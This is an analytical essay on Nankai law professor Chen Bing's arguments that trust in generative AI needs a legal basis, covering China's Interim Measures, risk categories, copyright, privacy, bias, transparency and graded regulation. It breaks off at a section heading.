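# Chen Bing (陈兵) on the legal foundations of trustworthy generative AI

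## Why does Chen Bing think trust in generative AI needs a legal basis?

Chen Bing (陈兵) is a law professor at Nankai University in Tianjin, China, who writes on how the state should govern generative AI, meaning models that train on large amounts of data to produce text, images, audio, video or code. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chen began to argue that people had good reason to distrust such systems, that their distrust would hold the technology back, and that China needed law to deal with both problems. Chen's term for law is 法治 (*fazhi*), usually translated as "rule of law", which covers enforcement and remedies for people who suffer harm as well as enacted rules, all within China's socialist legal system.

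Chen came to the subject from economic law, the branch of Chinese law that covers competition and the state's management of the market. Nankai University School of Law's *Chen Bing* (2021), a staff profile, lists the challenge of big data and AI to "economic rule of law" among Chen's research interests, and director of the university's Competition Law Research Center among Chen's posts. This background shows in Chen's explanations of why distrust matters, which usually focus on harm to an industry.

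Chen first made the argument in two commentaries in the financial daily *China Business News* (第一财经日报). In the first, on 19 April 2023, he called for a "scientific and prudent" legal framework. The second, written with Lin Siyu and published on 25 April, had the "crisis of trust" in its title. In a 2024 paper in the journal *Laws*, Chen and Chen Jiaying extended the argument to artificial general intelligence, AI with a human's range of abilities. The fullest statement is a preprint, Chen (2025), in *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development*. Although it was posted in February 2025, its latest dated reference is from 2023, and Chen still describes the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as a bill. It is therefore best read as an argument from the months around China's first rules on generative AI.

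Worry about trust in AI was already common in Chinese policy circles by then, and Chen added a reason to address it through law. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a slide deck from 29 March 2023, Wang Yuntao (2023) told an audience that "AI trust issues continue to emerge". Wang, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, cited Tesla crashes, deepfakes and a pair of glasses that reportedly fooled the face locks of 19 phones.

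Chen's preprint interprets the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services. Seven government departments, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University describes them as China's first special legislation for generative AI, though they are departmental rules, which rank below a statute. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that offers the service. It must use training data from lawful sources, protect personal information, and take responsibility for outputs as a producer of online content. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (Qin Ruibiao, 2024) sums up the governance strategy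 as risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithm transparency, and objects that all three were developed for an older kind of AI and do not yet fit large models.

Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how China balances regulation and innovation, describes the April 2023 draft of the Measures as extremely focused on control and the July text as a sharp turn towards innovation. Chen's two commentaries appeared between the draft and the final text.

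### From distrust to law

Chen calls the lack of trust in generative AI "actually legitimate". A large model is a black box, in that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and developers cannot predict what it will produce once they have trained it. It also invents answers when a question falls outside what it has learned. Meanwhile, Chen writes, the uses of these models are shifting from "tool" to "decision-maker" in fields such as medicine and finance. If the distrust is justified, a publicity campaign cannot resolve it, and something about the systems or the people who run them has to change.

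Chen also argues that, in the long run, distrust "will seriously hinder the development of generative AI" and hold back the digital economy and even the real economy. A system that keeps making mistakes loses the public's confidence, which slows development. Slower development in turn leaves the mistakes in place, though Chen leaves this link unstated. Data leaks and unclear liability add to the same cycle. When people catch a language model producing insults or discriminatory content, Chen notes, they boycott the product, which directly harms the company's commercial interests.

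Chen thinks the repair cannot be left to engineers alone, even though they have every incentive to do it, because AI "may never be perfect". Some risk remains after every safeguard, which Chen calls residual risk. Somebody then has to decide how much of it a society will accept and who pays when it causes harm, and more engineering does not settle those questions. Chen also adopts the legal theorist Chen Jinghui's view that industry experts should have the greater say on questions internal to their industry, while lawyers should have the last word on the legal questions it raises. Lawyers do not need to master the technology for this, though Chen admits that it remains unresolved whether engineers can meet lawyers' demands.

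This is the weakest step in the argument, partly because of what Chen says elsewhere in the preprint. In a passage asking for state support of the industry, Chen suggests that enough computing power could greatly reduce the risks of generative AI. If so, a technical fix would solve much of the problem that the argument reserves for law. Chen doesn't reconcile the two passages. The better reading is probably that computing power reduces the number of failures and law deals with the rest, but then the case for law depends more on liability and remedies than on making systems work.

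According to Chen, law gives people grounds for trust by imposing duties and providing remedies. A security review before release makes a product more credible. Disclosure about training data and algorithms builds users' confidence, as do channels for reporting bad outputs. Liability rules establish whom an injured person can pursue.

Chen also sees limits to law, calling it an important tool but "not an omnipotent artifact". Regulation should "remain modest", and new legislation should come gradually and rest on sufficient evidence. Chen approves, for example, of how the accuracy rule was relaxed. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate. Chen reasons that, because a model cannot tell truth from falsehood as a person does, providers could only have complied by having people check the outputs, which would have been expensive and made the product worse. The final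 text instead asks providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable.

Chen supports this moderation by surveying foreign practice, arguing that the EU's approach burdens companies too heavily, American guidelines are not binding, and British principles are too vague to apply. The moderate position is reasonable but hard to test. Chen says regulators should "reasonably" set indicators for how strict to be but proposes none, so almost any rule could count as too strict or too lax.

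### Three legal goals and four elements of trustworthiness

Chen thinks the law should aim to make generative AI secure, reliable and controllable.

Security covers both the system and the people around it. Data should be collected, stripped of identifying details, labelled and used for training without leaks, breaches of privacy or the spread of dangerous information. Providers should train their staff and encrypt their databases, and the government should make clear who has which rights and duties. Security is not absolute, and Chen wants to excuse providers, fully or partly, in cases of force majeure or malicious attack.

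Reliability means that AI meets ethical and legal requirements and makes decisions "accurately, fairly, and safely". Chen hopes that AI will decide with less bias than people do. Since AI will always have flaws, the standard for reliability should change as the technology improves.

Controllability means that people (providers, users or regulators) decide whether and how AI generates content. Chen treats it as a continuing process and uses ChatGPT to show what it would involve. The provider would assess residual risks, monitor and repair the system, filter its outputs, and give ordinary users only basic functions while trained professionals get more.

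The trio is not really Chen's own. It repeats an official formula: a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo on 31 October 2018 called for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". (The 2024 paper quotes the session but dates it to 2023, by which time that Politburo had left office.)

The 2024 paper defines trustworthy AI through a different list: stability, interpretability, privacy protection and fairness. It traces these four elements instead to documents from the payments firm Ant Group in 2020 and from the retailer JD.com, jointly with CAICT, in 2021.

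| Element in the 2024 paper | Nearest goal in the preprint | How they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability: right decisions despite noise or attack | Security and reliability | Stability asks the system to withstand attacks; the security goal may excuse the provider when an attack succeeds |
| Interpretability: people can understand a decision | Reliability, in passing | Chen asks governments for rules on algorithm transparency, but no goal requires decisions that people can understand |
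| Privacy protection | Security | Security also covers dangerous content and the conduct of providers |
| Fairness: equitable treatment of different groups | Reliability | Reliability mixes fairness with accuracy and legality |
| None | Controllability | The 2024 paper treats human oversight as a separate principle, outside the four |

Chen's case begins with the black box problem, yet interpretability is, oddly, not one of the three goals. Controllability takes its place, since people who cannot understand a system can at least restrict who uses it, filter its output and switch it off. That may well be a more realistic demand, but it doesn't resolve the original reason for distrust.

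### Is there a crisis of trust?

This argument depends on people distrusting generative AI, but neither paper measures trust. Chen writes in the preprint that society's doubts are "sharply increasing", citing in a note a news report on Italy's ban of ChatGPT in spring 2023. A regulator's order is weak evidence of what the public thinks, and Chen acknowledges in the same note that the ban was strictly a temporary injunction and that the service had since returned.

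For consumer chatbots, the prediction that distrust would seriously hinder development looks wrong, because whatever doubts people had in 2023 did not stop them from using the products. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, the news site Tech.eu reported, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in all in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

However, people can use a technology without trusting it. Xinmin Weekly (2023), a Shanghai magazine, described a public that does not trust digital platforms but cannot avoid them, because so much work, study, shopping and news depends on them. The magazine was writing about social media, and the comparison with generative AI is limited because a person in 2023 could do without a chatbot far more easily than without a messaging app.

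Chen's worry may apply better in settings where mistakes have serious consequences. *塑造 AI 驅動的未來* (Shaping an AI-driven future), from the publisher Elsevier, reports that 94% of the researchers and clinicians surveyed think AI could be used to spread misinformation, and 86% worry that it could cause serious errors or accidents. 58% said that training a model to be factually accurate, ethical and harmless would greatly increase their trust in it. Knowing that the model uses current information did the most to make them comfortable using AI tools. These are requests to developers, but a law could require the same things, so the answers don't refute Chen. They do suggest that a legal duty earns professionals' trust only if it improves the product.

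In the same survey, 82% of doctors feared that physicians would come to rely too much on AI in clinical decisions. Some scholars think this opposite problem, too much trust, is the main one. Tan Zuocai (2023) of Wuhan University, writing within weeks of Chen's commentaries, listed high trust in algorithms among the chief causes of ChatGPT's legal risks in *ChatGPT的法律风险与治理路径*. Tan wants the law to promote "limited trust" and to vary what providers must disclose with the user's expertise. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Michigan working paper, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) ask why dealing with generative AI "feels so safe" yet remains risky. In a well-known example reported in Xinmin Weekly, a Samsung technician who was stuck on a piece of code trusted ChatGPT enough to upload the company's core code for help.

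If Tan is right, Chen's economic argument for law fails and only the argument for protecting users remains, with growth as a side benefit at most. People who trust a system too readily will keep using it, so industry has little to fear from them. But they also won't check its answers or guard their data, which gives the state more reason to set duties for the provider.

In *眼见未必为实* (Seeing may not be believing), Wang Zhanghua, Li Chengcheng and Zeng Yuzhi discuss yet another kind of trust, the trust people place in one another and in what they see. Convincing fakes damage this trust even if everyone regards the software as excellent. Wang, Li and Zeng propose a mixture of law, technology and public participation. Making chatbots more reliable would do little to solve this problem, and might make the fakes better.

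### Two other Chinese answers

Trust is an attitude that people hold, while trustworthiness is a quality of a system. Hu Xiaomeng, Chen Liyuan and Liu Zhengyuan (2024) focus on the relation between the two in *大语言模型的信任建构* (The Trust Construction of Large Language Models). They observe that industry has put a great deal of technical work into trustworthy AI, but public trust has not risen much. This supports Chen Bing's claim that engineering alone does not remove distrust. It also poses a problem for Chen Bing's argument, because if better systems do not automatically win trust, better rules may not either.

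Hu and colleagues therefore ask for more than law. They want "cognitive" trust, a reasoned attitude that rests on effective supervision and draws on trust in people as well as in technology. Interpretability is central to their scheme but peripheral to Chen's three goals. Their governance system, which the government leads and others share in, is much like Chen's. They also want to teach people when trust is warranted, which is the only part of either programme that could correct excessive trust directly. Chen offers little on this beyond telling users how generative AI works and what the rules of use are.

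Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes further than Chen towards a legal solution in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang thinks AI legislation is stuck trying to balance efficiency, safety and innovation, because every gain for one looks like a loss for another. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law whose stated purpose is to build trust. The law would use trustworthiness to coordinate these three values rather than weigh it against them as a fourth, and would spell out what trustworthiness means for algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance itself.

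Wang Yi also explains how law produces trust, which Chen mostly takes for granted. Law defines rights and duties, sets the limits of acceptable conduct and guarantees remedies, so people can form stable expectations about strangers and institutions they cannot otherwise judge. On this view, a patient can trust a diagnostic model without understanding it, as long as they know that someone had to test it and that someone will be held responsible if it fails. This is the strongest version of the idea that trust needs a legal basis, and it applies even when the model's workings remain opaque.

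Chen, by contrast, sees trust as a reason to legislate, and the legislation should aim for the balance between development and security that Wang considers a dead end. A draft Chinese AI law, available in English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a plainer approach. Article 7 obliges developers, providers and users to take the measures needed to make products safe and reliable, and to bear legal liability for what they do. Article 8 requires them to be "honest and trustworthy", which makes trustworthiness a matter of how people behave.

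Wang's proposal would give courts and regulators a common purpose to guide their interpretation of the rules. This would be useful because, as Wang complains, China's AI provisions are scattered across separate laws, leaving gaps in some places and duplicate supervision in others. It is less clear that the proposal would remove the trade-offs. A three-month security review would delay a model by the same amount whether the statute named its purpose as safety or trust.

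## Which risks does he identify, and what does he say causes them?

Before proposing any rules, Chen sorts out what can go wrong with generative AI and why. Chen's preprint covers legal risks, ethical risks and risks to "social governance", a heading for output that is false, unreliable or beyond people's control. Chen traces each risk to missing rules, immature training techniques or both. His table comes down to this:

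| Kind of risk | Specific risks | Root cause | What Chen wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | Intellectual property; data security and personal information; fair competition | Missing rules | Stronger supervision |
| Ethical | Bias from training; misuse of generated content; trouble assigning blame and getting redress | Missing rules and immature techniques | Stronger supervision and faster technical development |
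| Social governance | False information; unreliable output | Immature techniques | Faster technical development |
| Social governance | Weak human control | Missing rules | Stronger supervision |

Chen recommends different state responses depending on the cause of the risk. He wants more supervision where rules are missing. If the problem is immature techniques, he wants the technology to develop faster, presumably because supervision cannot make a company do what nobody yet knows how to do.

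Chen also separates risks that people already posed from those specific to AI. People have always written falsehoods and insults, but a model can give the same bad answer to everyone who asks. Chen describes this as a move from "one-to-one risk to one-to-many risk".

The table lists missing rules as the cause of weak human control, but Chen's explanation is technical. He attributes it to the unpredictability of trained models and to a change in people's role, from writing a model's rules to correcting its errors. Perhaps Chen means that rules can make up for what engineers cannot control, but that would justify rules as a remedy without showing that their absence caused the problem.

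Other Chinese lawyers sort similar risks by the stage at which they arise. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* (Legal Risks and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence) places privacy and copyright violations in training, and false information, bias, loss of control and misuse in content generation. That arrangement helps a company see when to act. Chen's is more useful to a government deciding between regulation and research funding, if he has the causes right.

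### Misinformation

Language models invent answers and sometimes insert material from elsewhere, and users who believe the result pass it on. Chen notes that people also deliberately use ChatGPT to write rumours and fake academic papers. The 2024 paper adds that the tools are so cheap and easy to use that almost anyone can do this, sometimes just to attract web traffic.

Chen is particularly concerned about the burden of checking AI-generated content. Invented content built from huge datasets is hard to recognise, so people have to do more checking, and a user who skips it may be unable to bear the consequences. A reader who cannot tell invented content from accurate answers has to check both.

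Chen gives the example of a Sony photography prize winner who revealed that the winning picture was AI-generated. According to Chen, the winner confirmed that people cannot currently recognise AI-generated content. A single jury's failure to recognise one such picture is too little evidence for such a general claim.

Chen's explanation that the techniques are immature accounts well for invented answers but poorly for deliberate rumours, since a better model can write more convincing ones. He partly allows for this by listing the misuse of content separately, as an ethical risk caused by faulty rules.

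Chinese authorities have since relied heavily on rules. Measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). In February 2026, internet regulators cracked down on people spreading falsehoods without an AI label, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's AI monthly. The Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes in September. Under the guidelines, people who use AI-generated faces or voices to spread false claims can face legal liability, Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports.

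### Data and privacy

AI services usually ask users for a broad authorisation, which few people read closely. Chen worries that a service can then gather private information without the user noticing, or collect more than the user agreed to. It can also build a profile of someone from how often, how and why they use it. Things people say in confidence may end up in the training data, and because the model is a black box, it is hard to find out what happened to them.

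Chen's example is OpenAI, which in 2023 used a small sample of each customer's data to improve its models. Customers who objected had to email the company.

Chen's main evidence that such data is unsafe is the ChatGPT leak of 20 March 2023, but he misstates its scale. He writes that the data of 12% of users of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, may have been compromised. The OpenAI statement he cites, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, gives the figure as 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a particular nine-hour window. He also dates the statement to the day of the leak, but OpenAI published it on 24 March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Vulnerability May Have Exposed Users' Payment Information*.

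The leak was still serious for the people it affected. Some users could see another person's name, email address and payment address, along with their card's type, expiry date and last four digits. Some could see the titles of a stranger's chats and possibly the first message of a new chat. OpenAI believed that very few people's payment details had reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page to see them. Chen offers no other source for this assessment.

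The cause of the leak is a bigger problem for Chen's argument than the percentage. ChatGPT's servers fetched user information through a shared pool of connections. Because of a bug in an open-source library, if a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and the next person's request could pick it up. This usually produced an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the expected type and the server passed it on. Early that morning, a change OpenAI made to its own server caused a surge in cancelled requests.

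The incident did not involve the model, its training or the black box, so an online shop using the same library could have leaked its customers' details in the same way. It supports a general point about companies that store sensitive conversations, but it isn't evidence of the risks Chen describes, such as vague consent and the reuse of chats for training. The Samsung technician who pasted company code into ChatGPT would have been a better example.

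"Missing rules" also doesn't explain the privacy risks well, because China has had a Personal Information Protection Law since 2021. *生成式人工智能个人信息利用的规范体系* (A Normative Framework for Personal Information Utilization in Generative Artificial Intelligence) argues instead that generative AI strains existing requirements to obtain informed consent and collect no more data than necessary. It proposes different levels of consent for different kinds of information, a less absolute standard for anonymity, and workable ways for people to have their data corrected or erased.

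The Supreme People's Court has since settled part of the question. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that developers may generally train on lawfully public personal information if they stay within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly objected. The law requires consent where the use significantly affects someone's rights. Judges are to consider how sensitive the information is and what uses the person could have expected. This rule concerns public information, so it does not address Chen's worry about private chats.

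### Bias

Models pick up the prejudices in the human-written text they learn from. Chen fears that a model's capacity for self-learning will spread discriminatory content quickly and widely. If the authorities do nothing, the public may conclude that the law accepts such content.

The 2024 paper adds that developers can build in bias by choosing discriminatory factors or setting parameters badly, and that users can reinforce it through the feedback companies use to adjust their models. It also points out that training text is mostly in English and Chinese, which leaves speakers of smaller languages poorly served.

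Chen gives no documented case of a biased model in this part of the preprint, but researchers have since found good ones. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matching texts in African American English and standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had reduced openly racist statements but not the underlying prejudice.

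This supports Chen's explanation that bias comes from human text, but it complicates his remedies, because a regulator who checked only for insults would have passed these models. Chen is undecided about whether providers should have to eliminate discriminatory content, and wants to weigh the cost and the state of the technology first.

Chen also groups discrimination with content that conflicts with "current mainstream values", but these are separate problems. A model can treat every group equally and still contradict official opinion, and if mainstream opinion is prejudiced, a model that conforms to it will be biased.

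### Copyright in training data

To train a model, a company copies large numbers of works, many of them still under copyright. Chen writes that automatic collection and analysis are likely to infringe the owner's rights if they involve reproducing a work. He cites *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit that American artists filed in January 2023. He says that calling the practice fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without permission, would harm authors and crowd out their "living space", but most of the scholars he surveys want some exemption so that AI can develop. Chen favours letting owners refuse collection or demand removal, with duties to disclose training data to support those rights.

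His claim that rules are missing is best supported on copyright. In March 2026 the CCID research institute (赛迪研究院) found that China still had no detailed standard for fair use in AI training. It was unclear, for example, how courts should judge whether a use transforms the original work or damages the owner's market.

Lawyers advising companies have meanwhile become more cautious. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, warn that courts may well treat unlicensed training as a violation of the reproduction right, because the developer loads, analyses and stores the works on its servers. They add that mass scraping can count as unfair competition, for instance if the resulting service substantially replaces the platform the data came from.

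The Supreme People's Court omitted both fair use in training and copyright in AI output from its September 2026 opinions because it had no internal consensus on them, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026).

The United States has not settled the question either. In a March 2026 framework, the White House considers training on copyrighted material lawful but supports leaving the decision to the courts, according to a June bulletin from the website 中国保护知识产权网 (China IPR protection). Disputes have multiplied meanwhile. In February 2026 alone, Merits & Tree noted infringement accusations against ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 and a lawsuit by South Korea's three main broadcasters against OpenAI.

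### Copyright in what AI produces

Chen divides AI output into work AI creates entirely by itself, work it creates with people's assistance, and work it generates from a person's prompts. He says that only one of these forms directly involves people and that only this one may be copyrightable. He presumably means work created with people's assistance, which would leave prompted output without protection. He reasons that AI has no thoughts of its own and so cannot create, and that content derived from existing data often lacks originality.

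The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in *Li v. Liu*, decided on 27 November 2023. Li had made a picture of a woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu used it to illustrate an article without permission. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time*, Li had selected and ordered more than 150 prompts, set parameters, and adjusted both until the picture matched what Li had in mind. The court found that this involved enough intellectual effort and personal choice to make Li the author. It ruled out the model because Chinese law allows only people and legal entities to be authors, and the model's designers because they had created the tool, not the picture.

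So prompting can count as direct human involvement, a possibility Chen's scheme does not account for. The ruling is more recent than anything Chen cites, though he could have added it before posting the preprint in 2025. His position is closer to that of the US Copyright Office, which has refused to register images that people made with extensive prompting. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Office holds that people do not author details they could not have predicted.

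Chinese courts have since become more demanding, but they have not returned to Chen's categories. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) covers a 2025 ruling in which a court in Changshu protected an AI-generated image of a half heart. In March of that year, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because it found that AI had mainly generated them by itself, with too little original human input. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the plaintiff's appeal failed.

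Several later cases depended on proof. A creator named Zhou sued a company over a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant but had kept no record of making the picture, and offered the court a reconstruction instead. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, the Beijing Internet Court rejected this as an after-the-fact simulation and ruled for the company, and an appeal court upheld the decision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026* that a Shanghai court held in November 2025 that unstructured, list-like prompts are mere ideas, which copyright does not protect.

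Courts still protect creators who can show substantial work. Rouse's *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (2026) describes a case in which a Guangzhou court convicted two people of copying and reselling more than 1,700 short dramas made with AI.

Chen was right that copyright protection depends on a human contribution, but wrong to decide the question by the form of production. Courts ask how much a person chose and whether they can prove it, so one picture may be protected while another from the same program is not. This approach could change, because the Supreme People's Court has not settled the question.

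### Market concentration

Chen's background in competition law is most visible in his warning about monopoly, which many lists of AI risks omit. The Transformer, the basic design behind modern language models, is public, but Chen calls the cost of operating in this market "astronomical". The few companies that can pay it, such as Microsoft and Google, can add AI to products they already dominate and extend their power into new markets. The table attributes this to an "oligopoly economic model", which is almost circular, and to missing rules, although China has had an Anti-Monopoly Law since 2008. The cost of training is a better explanation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, has shown that a newcomer can break in, but it had the backing of a wealthy hedge fund. Xinhua's count of more than 6,600 Chinese AI companies in June 2026, which Global Times published, is weak evidence either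 way, because most AI companies do not train their own large models.

### Would more computing power reduce the risks?

Chen thinks computing power could greatly reduce the risks because it would let developers train models more and apply human standards on a larger scale. He puts this cautiously, as something that "could even be argued".

Most of the risks in Chen's table would remain even with faster chips. Faster chips would not settle who owns a picture or whether a company may train on private chats, and they would not have fixed the bug behind the ChatGPT leak. If only companies with vast computing resources can build safe models, the concentration that Chen fears gets worse. Larger models are not reliably less biased either. Hofmann and colleagues found that they showed less open prejudice against speakers of African American English but more hidden prejudice.

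The suggestion is most plausible for factual errors, but even there the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o3 (April 2025) reports the results of a test with questions about people. o3 gave more correct answers than its weaker predecessor o1, but it also invented answers 33% of the time, against 16% for o1, because it made more claims overall. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made far fewer factual errors than o3 in OpenAI's tests, so stronger models can be more accurate.

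Computing power is only part of the reason models invent answers. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that it happens largely because common training and testing methods reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers can change that scoring without adding computing power.

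## How much transparency and what kind of graded regulation does he propose?

Chen wants more supervision where he blames a risk on missing rules. Providers would undergo checks before release, explain their systems to regulators, and face stricter duties where the risk is greater. He builds this on the Interim Measures, whose Article 3 already calls for supervision by category and grade.

### Review before release

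Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, explain that a filing covers the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own assessment of it. The company must report any change within ten days and publish the filing's index number.

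Chen supports this review because it can catch problems early, but he warns that too broad a review would raise companies' costs and slow research and training. He therefore wants the law to state clearly which services it covers and how.

Chen expects the review to make products more credible on safety, explainability and accountability, but Article 17 selects services for review by their influence on the public. It could therefore miss an AI tool that a few clinics use for diagnosis, which could harm patients without swaying public opinion. Kawashima cites a Financial Times report that the checks include whether a model refuses to answer questions such as what happened at Tiananmen in 1989. Passing that test gives users little evidence that the model's medical or legal answers are right.

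Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the assessment a licensing requirement and cites lawyers who found it more demanding than the usual assessment for online services. But Zhang thinks the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry's growth. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict with them. If Zhang is right, Chen worries too much about the burden of review and too little about whether it protects anyone. Kawashima reports that providers had filed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so review did not close the market, though that figure leaves out companies that gave up.

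### Who should see what?

Under Article 19, regulators can inspect a service and ask the provider to explain its algorithm, its rules for labelling training data, and the source, scale and type of that data. Chen thinks this protects people better than remedies after the fact, because regulators can examine how a company trains its model before anyone is harmed. He also expects it to increase users' trust.

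Users do not see any of this information, however, so they have to trust the regulator to understand it and act on it. They can see only the filing number, the provider's statement of the service's intended users and uses, and labels on AI-generated content. Chen would add explanations of how generative AI works and better channels for reporting bad outputs.

Chen favours giving copyright owners the right to refuse collection of their works or demand their removal, but owners can exercise this right only if they know that a company has used their works. Confidential disclosure to a regulator wouldn't tell them, so they would need a public list of sources or some way to query the training data. Chen doesn't say which he has in mind. One possible approach is the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content.

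Chen opposes "absolute transparency" because it could force companies to reveal technical secrets and cause them irreparable losses. He approves of requiring officials to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential, a duty missing from the April 2023 draft. He also asks for clearer limits on what officials may demand. Zou and Zhang likewise list inspections under Article 19 among the provisions that lack operational detail. Chen doesn't provide that detail in either his preprint or his 2024 paper.

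The 2024 paper also argues that demanding more transparency is technically infeasible, because algorithms become harder to make transparent as models gain parameters and layers.

The commercial and technical objections apply to different kinds of information. A company knows where it got its training data and what instructions it gave the people who labelled it, so the model's complexity is no reason to withhold either. Nobody, including the company, can fully trace why a large model produced a particular sentence, so there is no secret to protect there. The technical objection is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's own definition of trustworthy AI, which includes interpretability.

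### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final Measures on several points that Chen discusses. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures | Chen's view |
|---|---|---|---|
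| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability | Approves of the change |
| Repeated bad output | Providers must prevent it within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must still correct the model, but without that deadline | Sees value in the old rule if officials can verify the repair |
| Disclosure | Information that could affect users' trust or choices | Explanations to inspectors, who must keep secrets | Approves, but wants clearer limits |
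| Review before release | All generative AI services for the public | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Supports review with a clear scope |

The accuracy duty was the most obviously unworkable. Read strictly, it would have banned any model that ever invents an answer, but Kawashima reads the final text as allowing some invention. The authorities also relaxed a matching duty on training data, so providers must now improve the data's truthfulness and accuracy rather than guarantee them. Under the final rules, providers and users must still avoid generating false or harmful information.

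Chen objected to the draft in his newspaper commentaries, but there is no evidence that he influenced the outcome. A vice president of the search company Baidu and a senior engineer at CAICT made the same case at a Renmin University conference about two weeks after the draft appeared, arguing that the accuracy requirement conflicted with how the technology works. Kawashima infers that AI developers and other government departments strongly opposed the draft. He also points to a 28 April meeting where the Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI and innovation as well as risk prevention.

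Chen is less happy about the loss of the three-month rule. He says the authorities deleted it because it was impractical, and he thinks they would handle violations better if they could check repairs. He suggests minimum technical standards, regular and surprise monitoring, manual tests, simulations and a transition period. The deletion was narrower than he implies. As Zou and Zhang note, Article 14 still requires providers to stop illegal output, correct the model through further training and report the incident.

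Chen's tests would help, but they cannot prove that a model will never give a bad answer again. If inspectors repeat a prompt 3,000 times after a repair and never see the bad answer, they can be about 95% confident that the prompt produces it less than once in every thousand attempts. Another wording might still produce it. A workable rule would have to set a maximum acceptable rate and specify which prompts it covers.

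Chen overlooks the change most relevant to his argument. The draft called for "necessary information that could influence users trust or choices", and the final Measures dropped this phrase. The draft let the authorities decide what providers should supply, so it may not have given users much in practice. But it was the only disclosure rule that mentioned users' trust, and Chen's whole case for regulation depends on trust.

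### What would Chen grade?

In their 2024 paper, Chen Bing and Chen Jiaying propose classifying ethical risks so that regulators can respond differently to each, and cite the EU's AI Act as an example. They also want a national industry committee to sort algorithms by use and help the authorities with registration, audits and accountability.

Chen suggests classifying data by whom it concerns (individuals, companies or government), how far it has been processed, and what rights are attached to it. Each type would have its own standards for protection and sharing. But the categories overlap. A public hospital's patient records are government data, personal data and private information at once, and Chen doesn't say which category should prevail.

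He would also grade users, reserving a chatbot's more advanced functions for trained professionals with a suitable purpose. This could prevent some misuse, but providers would have to check users' identity, background and reasons for using the service. That means collecting more personal information, which is one of the risks Chen wants to reduce.

Finally, he wants regulators with limited resources to vary their effort according to each provider's size and business. Size is a convenient but poor measure of risk, because a small company can run a dangerous service. Chen recognises that regulators must first understand the risks of AI systems, and wants better filing and review for that purpose. He also mentions different fees for different categories of provider and price competition to lower costs, but does not make clear who would pay whom.

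Chen doesn't specify in any of these schemes how sensitive data, how large a provider or how likely a harm must be to fall into a higher grade. He criticises the British method of assessing risk flexibly in each setting as "essentially inoperable" or extremely expensive to monitor. The same criticism applies to his own grading until someone adds numbers or at least clear tests.

Chinese regulators have shown that they can set measurable standards. A technical document from February 2024, which Kawashima describes as the working guide to the Measures, tells providers not to use a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful information. The 5% threshold is debatable, but a company can at least check whether it complies.

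### Testing rules in a sandbox

Chen proposes dealing with uncertainty through a regulatory sandbox, an idea he borrows from finance. Selected companies test new products for a limited time and on a limited scale, under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. Regulators learn about the technology and try out rules before applying them to everyone, while companies explain what is practical and help set the limits. Chen hopes this will prevent regulation from stopping an industry as soon as it begins.

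Regulators could use a sandbox to work out the thresholds that his grading lacks. For example, they could compare how many harmful outputs reach users under different testing requirements. But Chen doesn't say which rules regulators could relax, who would compensate a person harmed during a trial, or how to stop participating companies from shaping the rules in their favour.

### Grading by layer

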